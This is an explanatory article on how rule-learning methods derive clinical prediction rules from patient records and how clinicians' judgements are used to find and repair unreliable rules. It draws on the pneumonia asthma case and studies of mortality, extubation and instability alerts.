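# Checking machine-learned clinical rules against clinicians' judgement, and repairing the unreliable ones

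## What a learned clinical rule is, and how it can be accurate and still dangerous

A clinical prediction rule links a patient's characteristics to a likely outcome. For example, if a patient is very old and has very low blood pressure, then the risk of death is high. Specialists wrote such if-then rules by hand for the expert systems of the 1980s. A learning algorithm can instead derive them from patient records by searching for combinations of findings associated with an outcome. Clinicians can read these rules one by one, which they cannot do with many of the most accurate prediction models. Someone needs to read them because a rule can fit the records closely and still lead to harm when a hospital acts on it.

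### The asthma rule

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project at several American institutions, which tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods, a rule learner, produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatic patients the care that kept their death rate low.

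The team had hoped to use a neural network. The networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's two datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted patient characteristics. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But nobody could read what a network had learned, and if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had almost certainly found it too. The team could deal with asthma itself by retraining without the asthmatic patients, dropping the variable, or relabeling those patients as deaths, but they worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment, and a network might then rate them as low risk and recommend against admission. So the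 team chose logistic regression instead. Its asthma weight had the same fault, but the team could see the weight and correct it by changing one number from negative to zero or positive.

The project's own paper from the time contains little of this story. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Their error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so giving up the neural network lost little accuracy on these patients. The paper does not report the asthma rule, and mentions asthma only as one of 46 patient variables. The rule learner generated 738 rules, but the paper prints only two, one of which predicts that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 will die. The account of the asthma rule, and of the decision that followed, therefore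 rests largely on Caruana, who worked on the project and described it two decades later.

The pattern itself is better supported. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate, readable curve for each variable, to the same 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspect the cause is the same.

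That explanation is a judgement by clinicians. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who said it was "probably" a true pattern. The doctors attributed it to intensive treatment, and added that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The 1997 data could not show what would happen to these patients at home, because every patient in the data was in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That assumption probably fails for the patients covered by the asthma rule. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical. They suggested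 randomising clinicians instead, so that only some had the computer's predictions.

Whether the asthma rule is wrong depends on what it is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would forecast better with the rule. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient, however, needs to know the risk without that care. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is an experienced practitioner's impression rather than a count, though the chest pain and lung disease patterns suggest that a single dataset can contain several such things.

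### Rules, subgroups and test sets

A rule is a set of conditions on patient variables, joined by AND. An example from *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) is age over 75, AND systolic blood pressure below 80, AND a score below 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of responsiveness that runs from 3 to 15. The patients in the data who meet all three conditions are the rule's subgroup. Their number, or their share of all patients, is the rule's support. The rule's empirical risk is the share of the subgroup that had the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 20,000 patients meet the conditions and that 90 of the 200 died in hospital. The support is then 200 patients, or 1%, and the empirical risk is 45%. The 45% doesn't show why those patients died or what treatment they had received.

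A prediction model combines many rules, and AUC measures how well they perform together. It is an average over all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, so a serious error about a small subgroup barely changes it. If a subgroup includes 2% of the patients who died and 2% of those who survived, just under 4% of the pairs include any of its members. In the 2015 analysis of the pneumonia data, asthma lowered the predicted risk in the model with the highest AUC (0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression).

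Analysts normally compute AUC on patients who were not in the training data. An internal test set contains patients from the same source as the training data. Cooper and colleagues, for example, randomly chose 9,847 of their patients for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing. An external test set contains patients from another place or time.

A rule can be unreliable in several ways:

- A treatment lowers the risk of the patients who receive it, and the condition that prompted the treatment then looks protective, as asthma did.
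- A variable is miscoded, so that a recorded value does not mean what its label implies: one intensive care database holds the lowest possible coma score for patients with breathing tubes, whose responsiveness nobody could assess.
- A missing value carries information, because clinicians often skip a test when a patient looks well, and the absence of a result then predicts survival.
- The subgroup is so small that its outcomes are a matter of chance, which Caruana and colleagues think is the likely reason for an apparent drop in pneumonia risk above the age of 100.
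- Hospitals differ and practice changes, so a pattern from one place and period may not hold in the next.

### Why a test on the same source misses most of these faults

When analysts randomly split one set of records into training and test sets, both sets contain the same faults. The asthmatic patients in the pneumonia test set had gone to the same hospitals and received the same prompt treatment as those in the training set. They also died less often than other patients, so a test on them would have confirmed the rule.

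Testing on held-out records also misses coding errors. The database behind the pneumonia study stored both normal and missing results as zero. When Caruana and colleagues plotted risk against heart rate, they found that 91% of patients were recorded with a heart rate of zero and none with a rate between 40 and 120. A rule built on those zeros would do equally well on the held-out records, which contain the same zeros, but would fail in a hospital that entered actual heart rates.

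When Gennatas and colleagues deleted the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most, the model's AUC fell on held-out patients from the training source, so an analyst with only that internal test set would have kept the faulty rules. But AUC rose on patients from later years, and on the original patients after the database's managers had recoded some variables.

Chance patterns are the exception, since a coincidence in one group of patients is unlikely to recur in another. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when children could come off a ventilator. One of their rules had an empirical risk of zero, meaning that nobody in its subgroup came off successfully in the training data. Among patients who met the same conditions, 20% came off successfully in the internal test set and 40% in a second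 hospital. Digitale and colleagues attribute this to differences between the patient populations, although chance in a small subgroup could produce the same numbers. Their internal test set was also stricter than one from a random split would have been, because they divided the patients by date. Infections made up 12.8% of primary diagnoses in the training data but 30.9% in the test set.

An external test set catches more faults, particularly coding faults and habits peculiar to one hospital, but it can still miss a treatment effect. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and still showed the asthma pattern, presumably because doctors everywhere regard asthma as a danger sign and act on it. Testing the rule on records from another hospital with the same good practice would have confirmed it again. Someone has to know how hospitals treat such patients to recognise the fault.

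### Three studies that put the rules to clinicians

In the adult mortality study, Gennatas and colleagues used 24,508 intensive care cases from one Boston hospital, recorded between 2001 and 2008 in a public database called MIMIC-II. They predicted death in hospital from 17 variables, such as age, heart rate and type of admission.

The child extubation study, by Digitale and colleagues, covered 1,092 patients and 1,436 intubations (insertions of a breathing tube) in two paediatric intensive care units of one academic health system between 2013 and 2023. The outcome was successful extubation, meaning that staff removed the tube and did not have to reinsert it within 48 hours. The 238 patients in the second unit formed the external test set.

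The instability alert study, *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), used 627,958 hours of second-by-second heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen readings from 1,702 adults in intensive care in Guangzhou, China. The external test set was 4,177 patients from MIMIC-III, the successor to the Boston database. The outcome was an episode within the next three hours in which blood pressure or blood oxygen stayed below a set threshold for more than a minute and experts judged that treatment was warranted.

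In the child extubation study the outcome is desirable, so a high empirical risk means a high chance of coming off the ventilator. That study made a new prediction every four hours, and the instability alert study made one every minute, so the same patient can belong to a rule's subgroup in the morning but not in the afternoon.

Clinicians' actions also affect both outcomes, much as they affected the death rate of asthmatic patients. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when staff chose to remove the tube, and the child may have been ready earlier. Wang and colleagues counted an episode as a non-event if early treatment kept the readings above the threshold, so their data don't distinguish patients whom staff treated in time from those who were never in danger.

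The studies are not fully independent of one another either. Gennatas is also an author of the child extubation study, and the Boston hospital supplied patients to the other two studies.

All three use a version of expert-augmented machine learning (EAML). An algorithm derives a set of rules from the training records. Clinicians who haven't seen the empirical risk then judge whether the patients each rule describes face a higher or lower risk than patients overall. Wang and colleagues instead asked experts to score how well each rule agreed with clinical knowledge. Analysts rank the rules once by empirical risk and once by the clinicians' average rating, and use the difference between the two ranks to measure disagreement. Where the difference is large, they check the records to find out whether the data or the clinicians are mistaken. They then correct the data, delete the rule, or reduce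 its weight, and refit the model. Finally, they compare the repaired model with the original on patients from another hospital or a later period.

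## Deriving rules from patient records

The procedure begins with a set of rules that clinicians can read, and the learning method determines their form. In a rule ensemble, each rule has a weight, and the prediction for a patient comes from adding the weights of all the rules the patient meets. In a rule list, the rules have a fixed order, and the first one the patient meets gives the prediction. The number beside a rule therefore means something different in each form, and a reviewer who misreads it may disagree with the data only because of that mistake.

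### RuleFit: from trees to a short set of weighted rules

The adult mortality study and the child extubation study both used RuleFit, a three-step method from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008).

The first step is to grow decision trees. A decision tree divides patients using a series of yes/no questions, such as whether systolic blood pressure is below 80 and, if so, whether the patient is over 75. The final groups are called leaves, and every patient in a leaf gets the same prediction. RuleFit uses boosting, which grows hundreds of small trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, Friedman and Popescu fitted each tree to a different random fifth of the records, because more varied trees produce more varied rules.

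The second step turns the trees into rules by joining the answers along a path with AND, as in "systolic blood pressure below 80 AND age over 75". Friedman and Popescu take a rule from every group in the tree, including the intermediate ones, so a tree with *t* leaves gives 2(*t* − 1) rules, and 500 trees with six leaves each give 5,000. Gennatas and colleagues describe using only the paths that end in a leaf, which would leave out the shorter intermediate rules. Each patient then gets a 1 for every rule they meet and a 0 for the rest.

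The third step fits a lasso regression, which gives each rule a weight and sets most of the weights to zero. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, a₀ + Σₖ aₖ rₖ(xᵢ)) + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

The terms are as follows:

- yᵢ is the outcome of patient *i*, for example 1 for death and 0 for survival.
- rₖ(xᵢ) is 1 if patient *i* meets rule *k* and 0 otherwise, and aₖ is the weight of that rule.
- a₀ is the starting score, which applies to a patient who meets none of the rules.
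- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the score fits the outcome. For a yes/no outcome the score is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened.
- λ Σₖ |aₖ| is the penalty. Each unit of weight costs λ, whether the weight is positive or negative, so a rule keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than it costs.

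A larger λ leaves fewer rules. Analysts usually set λ by cross-validation. They repeatedly fit the model to one part of the training records and measure its error on the rest, then choose the λ with the lowest average error.

The penalty also discourages rules with very small subgroups. A rule that covers 1% of patients needs a weight about five times as large as one that covers half of them to have the same overall influence on the predictions, so its penalty is about five times as large. Friedman and Popescu left this imbalance in on purpose, because a rule with a tiny subgroup depends on very few patients. The penalty discourages rules that cover nearly everyone in the same way, because they depend on the few patients who fall outside them.

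The full version of RuleFit also includes the original variables, so that risk can rise steadily with age instead of jumping at a threshold. Clinicians who review only the rules would not see these extra terms. The equations in the adult mortality study contain only rules, and Digitale and colleagues likewise fitted their lasso to the table of ones and zeros.

Wang and colleagues took their rules from a random forest, which grows each tree independently on its own random resample of the records and averages the results. They then used a lasso in the same way. The three studies ended up with very different numbers of rules:

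| Study | Type of trees | Candidate rules | Rules left after the lasso | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gennatas and colleagues | Boosted | About 2,000 | 126 | 6% |
| Digitale and colleagues | Boosted | 96 | 46 | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Random forest | 3,198 | 389 | 12% |

Friedman and Popescu found that the lasso typically removes 80% to 90% of the candidates. The child extubation study kept a much larger share, but it started from an unusually small set. The study used cross-validation to choose λ, the number of leaves and the learning rate (how much each new tree contributes).

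Candidate rules can come from sources other than trees. *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (2019) describes a method that alternates between generating rules and refitting the regression, so earlier rules can change weight or drop out. Clinicians or a language model can also propose rules. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), a tutorial on a free software package, shows how to add rules the analyst specified in advance.

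### Rule lists: Bayesian Rule Lists and CORELS

A rule list reads like a triage protocol. In *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) built one to predict stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They used insurance claims for 12,586 patients, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, first collects every combination of findings that meets two limits set by the analyst. Here a combination had to apply to at least 10% of patients and contain at most two findings, which left about 2,200 candidates.

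The method then looks for lists that are probable given the data:

P(list | data) ∝ P(outcomes | list) × P(list)

The first factor is high when the list sorts patients into groups with clearly different stroke rates. The second, the prior, favours short lists with few conditions per rule. The analyst sets the prior by stating how many rules and conditions per rule to expect, here about three rules with one condition each. The 2,200 rules have too many possible orderings to score them all, so the program samples lists. It repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule at random, and accepts or rejects each change so that it spends most of its time on probable lists. It then reports the most probable list of typical length from the sample.

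One of the resulting lists was this:

| Line | Condition | Stroke risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8) |
| 2 | Else if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7) |
| 3 | Else if transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% (19.5–28.4) |
| 4 | Else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6) |
| 5 | Else if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2) |
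| 6 | Else if 70 or younger | 4.6% (3.9–5.4) |
| 7 | Else | 8.7% (7.9–9.6) |

The risk on each line is (strokes + 1) / (patients + 2), counting only the patients who matched no earlier line. Adding 1 and 2 hardly changes the figure for a large group, but it prevents extreme estimates for a small one. For example, no strokes among ten patients gives a risk of 8% rather than zero. The intervals help reviewers see how much of a disagreement could be due to chance.

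CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) approaches the same task as an exact search. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define the best list as the one with the lowest value of

share of patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for more than 1% of patients to be worth including. The program builds lists from the top down. Later rules apply only to patients whom earlier rules haven't classified, so they can't correct the earlier rules' mistakes. If the mistakes and penalty from the first few rules equal or exceed the total for the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that starts with those rules. Once it has checked or discarded every possible list, it has proved that no better one exists. On datasets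 with thousands of records and hundreds of candidate rules, it usually found the best list in seconds and completed the proof within about ten minutes.

CORELS produces a list of yes/no predictions. One example list predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and "no" for everyone else. Each label is the group's majority outcome, which is a drawback in medicine because most clinical outcomes are uncommon. If CORELS labelled the seven groups in the stroke list, it would predict a stroke only on the first line. The patients on the second line, almost half of whom had a stroke, would get the same "no" as those with a risk of 4.6%. Angelino and colleagues note that an analyst could weight the two outcomes differently, but they did not do this.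 An analyst who wants clinicians to review a CORELS list must also calculate each group's risk.

The proof of optimality covers only the fit to the training records and the candidate rules considered. A list could be provably optimal for the pneumonia data and still contain the asthma rule. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their models to make policy, because the models are not causal and leave out the costs of true and false positives and of gathering information.

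### Why order matters when clinicians review a list

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, of whom 80 died. A rule list predicts a 35% risk of death if blood pressure is low, "else if over 80" a risk of 12%, and otherwise 3%. The patients divide as follows:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, over 80 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
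| Low blood pressure, 80 or younger | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| Over 80, blood pressure not low | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Neither | 700 | 21 | 3% |

The 12% on the second line applies only to the 200 patients over 80 whose blood pressure was not low. The other 40 patients over 80 met the first line, so the second was not applied to them. In total, 40 of the 240 patients over 80 died, a risk of 16.7%.

A clinician who sees only the words "over 80" will think of all 240 patients over 80. If she says their risk is about twice the 8% average, she is right. But an analyst who compares her answer with the 12% in the list will record an overestimate, and may look for a nonexistent fault in the data or her judgement. The figure also depends on the order of the rules. If "over 80" came first, its risk would be 16.7%, and the risk for "else if low blood pressure" would be 32% instead of 35%.

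The fifth line of the stroke list has the same problem. If asked about patients over 60 with altered consciousness, many clinicians would think of people who had already had a stroke. Most of those people would have met an earlier line, so the 16.0% figure doesn't include them.

An analyst can avoid the mismatch by writing out the whole condition as "over 80 AND blood pressure not low". This describes the group that receives the 12% prediction, but the wording soon becomes unwieldy. The last line of the stroke list would have to exclude six earlier conditions. The analyst could instead keep the short wording and calculate the risk for everyone who meets it, which is 16.7% here. Clinicians can judge that risk more easily, but the list doesn't use it as a prediction for any patient. The full wording is better for a short list.

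### Why a rule's weight can contradict its risk

In a rule ensemble, a rule's subgroup is everyone who meets its conditions, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. A rule's weight is harder to interpret, because a patient often meets several rules at once and the regression sets each weight to allow for the others.

The same 1,000 patients show how far a weight can depart from the raw risk. Suppose an ensemble has three rules, and an analyst fits a logistic regression without a penalty:

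| Rule | Patients | Raw risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 100 | 35% | +2.71 |
| Over 80 | 240 | 16.7% | +1.48 |
| Low blood pressure AND over 80 | 40 | 40% | −1.12 |

The third rule describes the patients with the highest risk, yet its weight is negative. The weights add up on the log-odds scale, so each rule a patient meets multiplies the odds of death. Among patients who meet none of the rules, 21 died and 679 survived, which gives odds of about 0.03. Low blood pressure multiplies the odds by 15, and age over 80 multiplies them by 4.4. Together these two rules would give the 40 patients who meet both odds of about 2, a risk of 67%. Only 40% of them died, so the third rule has to lower the prediction. A lasso would shrink all three weights and might drop the third rule.

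Friedman and Popescu point out that a rule's weight is meant to show its influence after accounting for all the other rules, and may not show how useful the rule would be alone. Overlapping rules can also split one effect between them. *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (Kanamori, 2023) shows a RuleFit model that predicts low income in American census data. Four of its eight rules, with weights of 0.64, 0.41, 0.31 and 0.05, require that the person not be married to a civilian spouse. Someone who meets all four rules gets a total of about 1.4 from them, but no single line of the model shows this total.

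For this reason, expert-augmented machine learning compares the clinicians' ratings with the raw risk of each subgroup. A clinician who says that patients over 80 with low blood pressure are in great danger agrees with the data, whatever the sign of the weight. But the repair changes the weights. If an analyst deleted the third rule and left the others unchanged, the prediction for those 40 patients would rise from 40% to 67%, so the model has to be refitted after any deletion. Clinicians can also approve a rule's raw risk while its weight is wrong. To catch this, the analyst can compare the complete model's average prediction for the subgroup with the share of those patients who had the outcome.

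Some software, including the package in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*, lets the analyst forbid negative weights. This makes the model easier to read, but in the example it would remove the third rule's correction. The other two weights would then be a compromise between fitting the 40 patients who meet both rules and fitting the 260 who meet only one.

The instability alert system avoids the problem because its final rules have no weights. It gives an alert when a patient meets all the conditions of any rule. On average, 1.15 rules applied at each alert in the Guangzhou test set and 1.09 in the Boston data. Most alerts therefore depend on a single rule, and deleting a faulty rule would remove most of the alerts it causes.

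### Choices that make the review easier or harder

Review time depends largely on the number of rules. Clinicians in the adult mortality study took an average of 41 minutes to review 126 rules, and at that pace all 2,000 candidates would have taken about 11 hours. Gennatas and colleagues still think that reviewing all of them might have produced a better model. The lasso had chosen the 126 rules for their fit to the original records, and when the analysts deleted those that clinicians disputed, they had no approved replacements.

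The number of conditions in a rule affects whether a clinician can form an opinion about it. That number depends mainly on the size of the trees, since a tree with six leaves can produce rules with up to five conditions. Rules in the adult mortality study involved three to five variables. In the instability alert study, the final rules averaged 8.9 conditions, many of them statistical measures of a trend, such as a standardised score for how steadily blood pressure had been falling. Few people can picture the patients who meet nine such conditions. For bedside use, Wang and colleagues dealt with this by translating the 180 final rules into nine simple patterns, such as rising heart rate with falling blood pressure, although two rules with the same pattern can have different thresholds.

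*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) describes a way to get shorter rules. Ordinary RuleFit turns a path with three conditions into three rules: one with the first condition, one with the first two, and one with all three. The new method forms all seven possible combinations and penalises longer rules more heavily. If the third condition alone explains the outcome, the model can use a rule with just that condition, and the clinician judges one condition instead of three.

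A higher minimum support makes each rule's estimated risk more certain but excludes more small groups of patients. The 10% minimum in the stroke study meant that every candidate rule applied to at least 1,259 patients, so its overall risk was fairly certain. In the example above, the same minimum would have excluded the 40 patients over 80 with low blood pressure, who were 4% of the total and had the highest risk. In CORELS, λ also sets a minimum. Deleting a rule lowers the total penalty by λ and raises the error rate by at most the share of patients the rule classifies, so a rule that classifies a smaller share than λ cannot belong to the best list.

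A rule's support can be misleading when a model makes repeated predictions for the same patient. The child extubation study had 56,378 four-hour periods from 1,436 intubations. One of its rules covered children who had been on a ventilator between 336 and 3,068 hours. A single child ventilated for the full 3,068 hours could contribute about 680 periods to that subgroup. A subgroup with thousands of periods may therefore contain only a few children, so reviewers should also see the number of patients.

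### How accurate rule models are

Readable models can predict about as well as less readable ones, though analysts often assume otherwise. On the stroke data in 2015, the Bayesian rule list had an AUC of 0.756, against 0.774 for a random forest and 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points score that doctors used for the same purpose. Averaging over all the sampled lists raised the AUC to 0.775, but an average of thousands of lists is not readable. In the adult mortality study, RuleFit did better than a random forest on held-out patients, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy among patients who died and the accuracy among those who survived) of 74.4% against 67.3%. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off between "will die" and "will survive", so that choice may explain part of the gap.

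The 2026 instability alert study compared rules with a random forest using the F1 score, which combines the share of events predicted with the share of alerts that were correct. The score on the internal test set rose from 0.48 to 0.52 after the lasso, before any expert had seen the rules. Wang and colleagues had also used that test set to choose the forest's settings, so these figures may be somewhat too high. On the Boston patients, the final system scored 0.53, against 0.48 for the random forest at its best cut-off. The forest predicted slightly more of the 2,529 events (1,109 against 1,045), so the rules scored higher because they gave fewer false alarms. Experts had revised the rules by then, so this result does not show how well rules perform without expert revision.

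XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, outperformed the forest on the Boston patients, with an AUC of 0.852 compared with 0.832. The final rule system has no AUC because it gives alerts instead of graded risks. These studies suggest that a set of rules can match the forest it came from, but they do not show whether it can match the best available model.

### Warnings that need no clinician

An analyst can find some unreliable rules from the data alone, before clinicians spend time reviewing them. The simplest check is to recalculate each rule's risk on held-out patients. In the child extubation study, this would have shown that the rule with an empirical risk of zero was unreliable.

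Another check is to learn the rules again from resampled records. The analyst draws patients at random from the training set, repeats the whole derivation, and counts how often each rule, or a variant with a slightly different threshold, reappears. A rule that appears in only a few of 100 repetitions probably arose by chance. Decision trees are known to change completely after small changes in the data. Letham and colleagues learned their stroke list five times, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time, and found considerable overlap between the lists. This is weak evidence of stability, because any two of the five training sets shared three quarters of their patients.

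The whole derivation needs repeating, not only the final regression. Spadaccini and colleagues point out that RuleFit uses the same patients twice, first to find the rules and then to weight them. The rules fit those patients well because they were built to, so a margin of error calculated as if the rules were fixed in advance will be too narrow. Their own remedy is to add noise. They fit a random forest, replace the real outcomes with simulated ones drawn around its predictions, and take the rules from a new forest grown on the simulated outcomes.

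A stable rule can still be unsound. Treatment effects and coding errors usually involve many patients, so the rules they produce reappear in nearly every resample and also pass tests on held-out records.

A more ambitious approach tries to predict when a rule will be right. Valente, Paredes and Henriques (2021), in *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets*, use rules that give a prediction for everybody, such as "if over 80 with more than one other illness, then death, else survival". For each rule they mark every training patient as 1 if the rule was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then train a separate model to predict that mark from the patient's characteristics. For a new patient, each rule's vote counts in proportion to its predicted chance of being right:

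risk = Σ (rule's prediction × chance that it is right) / Σ (chance that it is right)

With ten rules, this raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.89 on a heart disease dataset and from 0.85 to 0.90 on a mammography dataset, compared with weighting each rule by its overall accuracy. It made little difference on a breast cancer dataset, where the AUC was already 0.98.

The gain is less impressive than it first appears because the ten extra models are ten further predictions of the outcome. If a rule predicts death, for example, the chance that it is right is the chance that the patient will die. Each model uses all the patient's variables, so it is not surprising that the ten improve on ten short rules. The models also learn from the same records as the rules. If staff miscoded patients with breathing tubes as having low coma scores, the models will learn how the outcome varies with the miscoded score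 and will assign high confidence to a rule that fails wherever staff record the score properly. Valente and colleagues themselves hold that medical experts must validate any rules derived from data.

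## Asking clinicians what they expect of each rule

Once the rules are in readable form, the analyst surveys clinicians about them. A badly designed survey can itself create disagreements, leading the analyst to look for faults that don't exist.

### What the clinician sees

Gennatas and colleagues built a website that presented one rule at a time, in random order. The algorithm's condition "age 73.65 or below", for example, appeared as "56.17 (16.01–73.65)", the median age in the subgroup followed by the lowest and highest. A second line gave the same figures for all patients. The website did not show the empirical risk. The clinician chose one of five answers, from a highly decreased to a highly increased risk of death, with "no effect" in the middle.

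Digitale and colleagues used almost the same layout. For variables with categories, their survey gave the most common value and listed the others that occurred. One rule described this subgroup:

| Variable | Subgroup | All training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hours intubated | 12 (12–12) | 132 (12–3,072) |
| State Behavioral Scale (lower means more sedated) | −0.3 (−1.3 to 2) | −1 (−3 to 2) |
| Breathing trial 8–12 hours earlier | Most often not assessed; some inconclusive, failed or passed | The same, but some ineligible |

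In a breathing trial, staff turn the ventilator down to see whether the child can breathe unaided. Each clinician rated whether children in the subgroup had "a higher or lower chance of successful extubation 12 hours from now" than all the training patients, from 1 for "much higher" to 5 for "much lower". The average answer was 1.75, so on average the clinicians expected these children to have a higher chance of success.

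Medians and ranges help a clinician picture a typical patient, but they don't show how many values are missing. In the adult mortality study, 54% of patients had no recorded oxygen ratio (the oxygen in the blood relative to the oxygen breathed in), and the analysts filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Several subgroups then had a median of exactly 332.6, which a clinician would naturally mistake for a measured value.

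The layout also leaves out every variable not in the rule. Clinicians in the child extubation study gave similar ratings to two subgroups with low coma scores, but their ratings fitted the data much better for one than for the other. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the two groups of children differed in other ways. Adding the main diagnosis and the share of missing values to every question would tell raters more about the patients but make the survey longer.

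### Four surveys compared

In a fourth study, *CRTRE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) derived rules that predict heart disease, the return of oesophageal cancer, and death among patients with cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine. Three doctors from each of three departments (cardiology, neurosurgery, and ear, nose and throat) rated whether each rule "contains causality".

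| Study | Raters | Rules | What they judged | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gennatas and colleagues | 15 hospitalists and intensive care clinicians | 126 | Risk of death compared with all patients | 1–5 | 41 minutes (mean) |
| Digitale and colleagues | 12 attending physicians, 7 fellows, 4 nurses, 2 respiratory therapists | 46 | Chance of successful extubation compared with all patients | 1–5 | 20 minutes (median) |
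| Wang and colleagues (instability alerts) | 3 clinical experts | 389 | Agreement with clinical knowledge | 1–3 | Not reported |
| CRTRE | 9 doctors | 15 printed | Whether the rule contains causality | 1–4 | Not reported |

The adult mortality raters spent about 20 seconds on each rule and the child extubation raters about 26. That is enough time for a first impression, but hardly enough to work out how a hospital's practices might have shaped the data. Gennatas and colleagues invited their raters by email, paid them $100 each and had them watch an instruction video first. All 15 answered every question.

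In the second stage of the instability alert study, 15 experts received much more information about each of the 180 remaining rules: the training cases that had set off an alert, the values of all 40 variables at that moment, and the vital signs from the three hours before. Raw cases include many details that a median leaves out, but they take far longer to review. The experts also saw no patients for whom the rule had not given an alert.

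### How the question changes the answer

An analyst can check a clinician's answer to "What is this group's risk?" against the records, but not an answer to "Is this rule plausible?" *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines the more plausible of two models as the one a user is more likely to accept, and calls plausibility "inherently subjective". In its examples of rules that predict a city's quality of life, users gave high ratings to "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" and low ratings to a rule that counted the records made and the companies based there, although both were good predictors.

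Detail can also make a rule more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 390 paid online participants pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, that applied to similar numbers of cases, and asked which was more plausible. Across about 3,000 judgements, participants showed no preference for the shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they tended to prefer the longer ones. The researchers relate this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The participants were lay people judging rules about mushrooms, films, cities and traffic accidents, so the effect may be weaker among clinicians. But the long rules in the instability alert study contain a lot of detail that could sway a reviewer.

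The greater danger is that reviewers accept whatever they can explain. The doctors on the pneumonia project explained the asthma rule by prompt treatment, and they might well have rated it highly plausible. If asked before seeing the rule, most doctors would probably say that asthmatic patients with pneumonia have a higher risk of death, and the conflict with the data would expose the problem.

Clinicians who review rules for plausibility also tend to approve most of them. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts found six of seven learned rules reasonable and useful. They also commented that some of the approved rules were too general, which was more informative than the approval itself.

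In the instability alert study, a score of 1 meant that a rule fitted poorly with clinical knowledge, 2 that it needed refinement and 3 that it was strongly consistent with practice. Wang and colleagues excluded a rule if its average score was 1 and its accuracy was in the lowest third. An average of 1 required all three experts to give the lowest score, so a single higher score prevented exclusion on this basis. This criterion could remove at most 130 of the 389 rules, but 209 were removed, so Wang and colleagues must have used other criteria too. The paper mentions one, which excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling.

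Asking doctors whether a rule is causal creates another problem. On the CRTRE scale, scores of 4 and 3 mean that the doctor strongly agrees or agrees that the rule contains causality, while 2 and 1 mean disagreement "with this rule". A doctor who considers a rule a good predictor but not a cause has no obvious answer. Of the 15 printed rules, 12 received the top score. One of them infers heart disease from abnormalities on an electrocardiogram, which are signs of the disease, not causes. Another reads "if aa", followed by a code that apparently means death within 360 days. The doctors could not have judged this rule unless they saw a fuller version.

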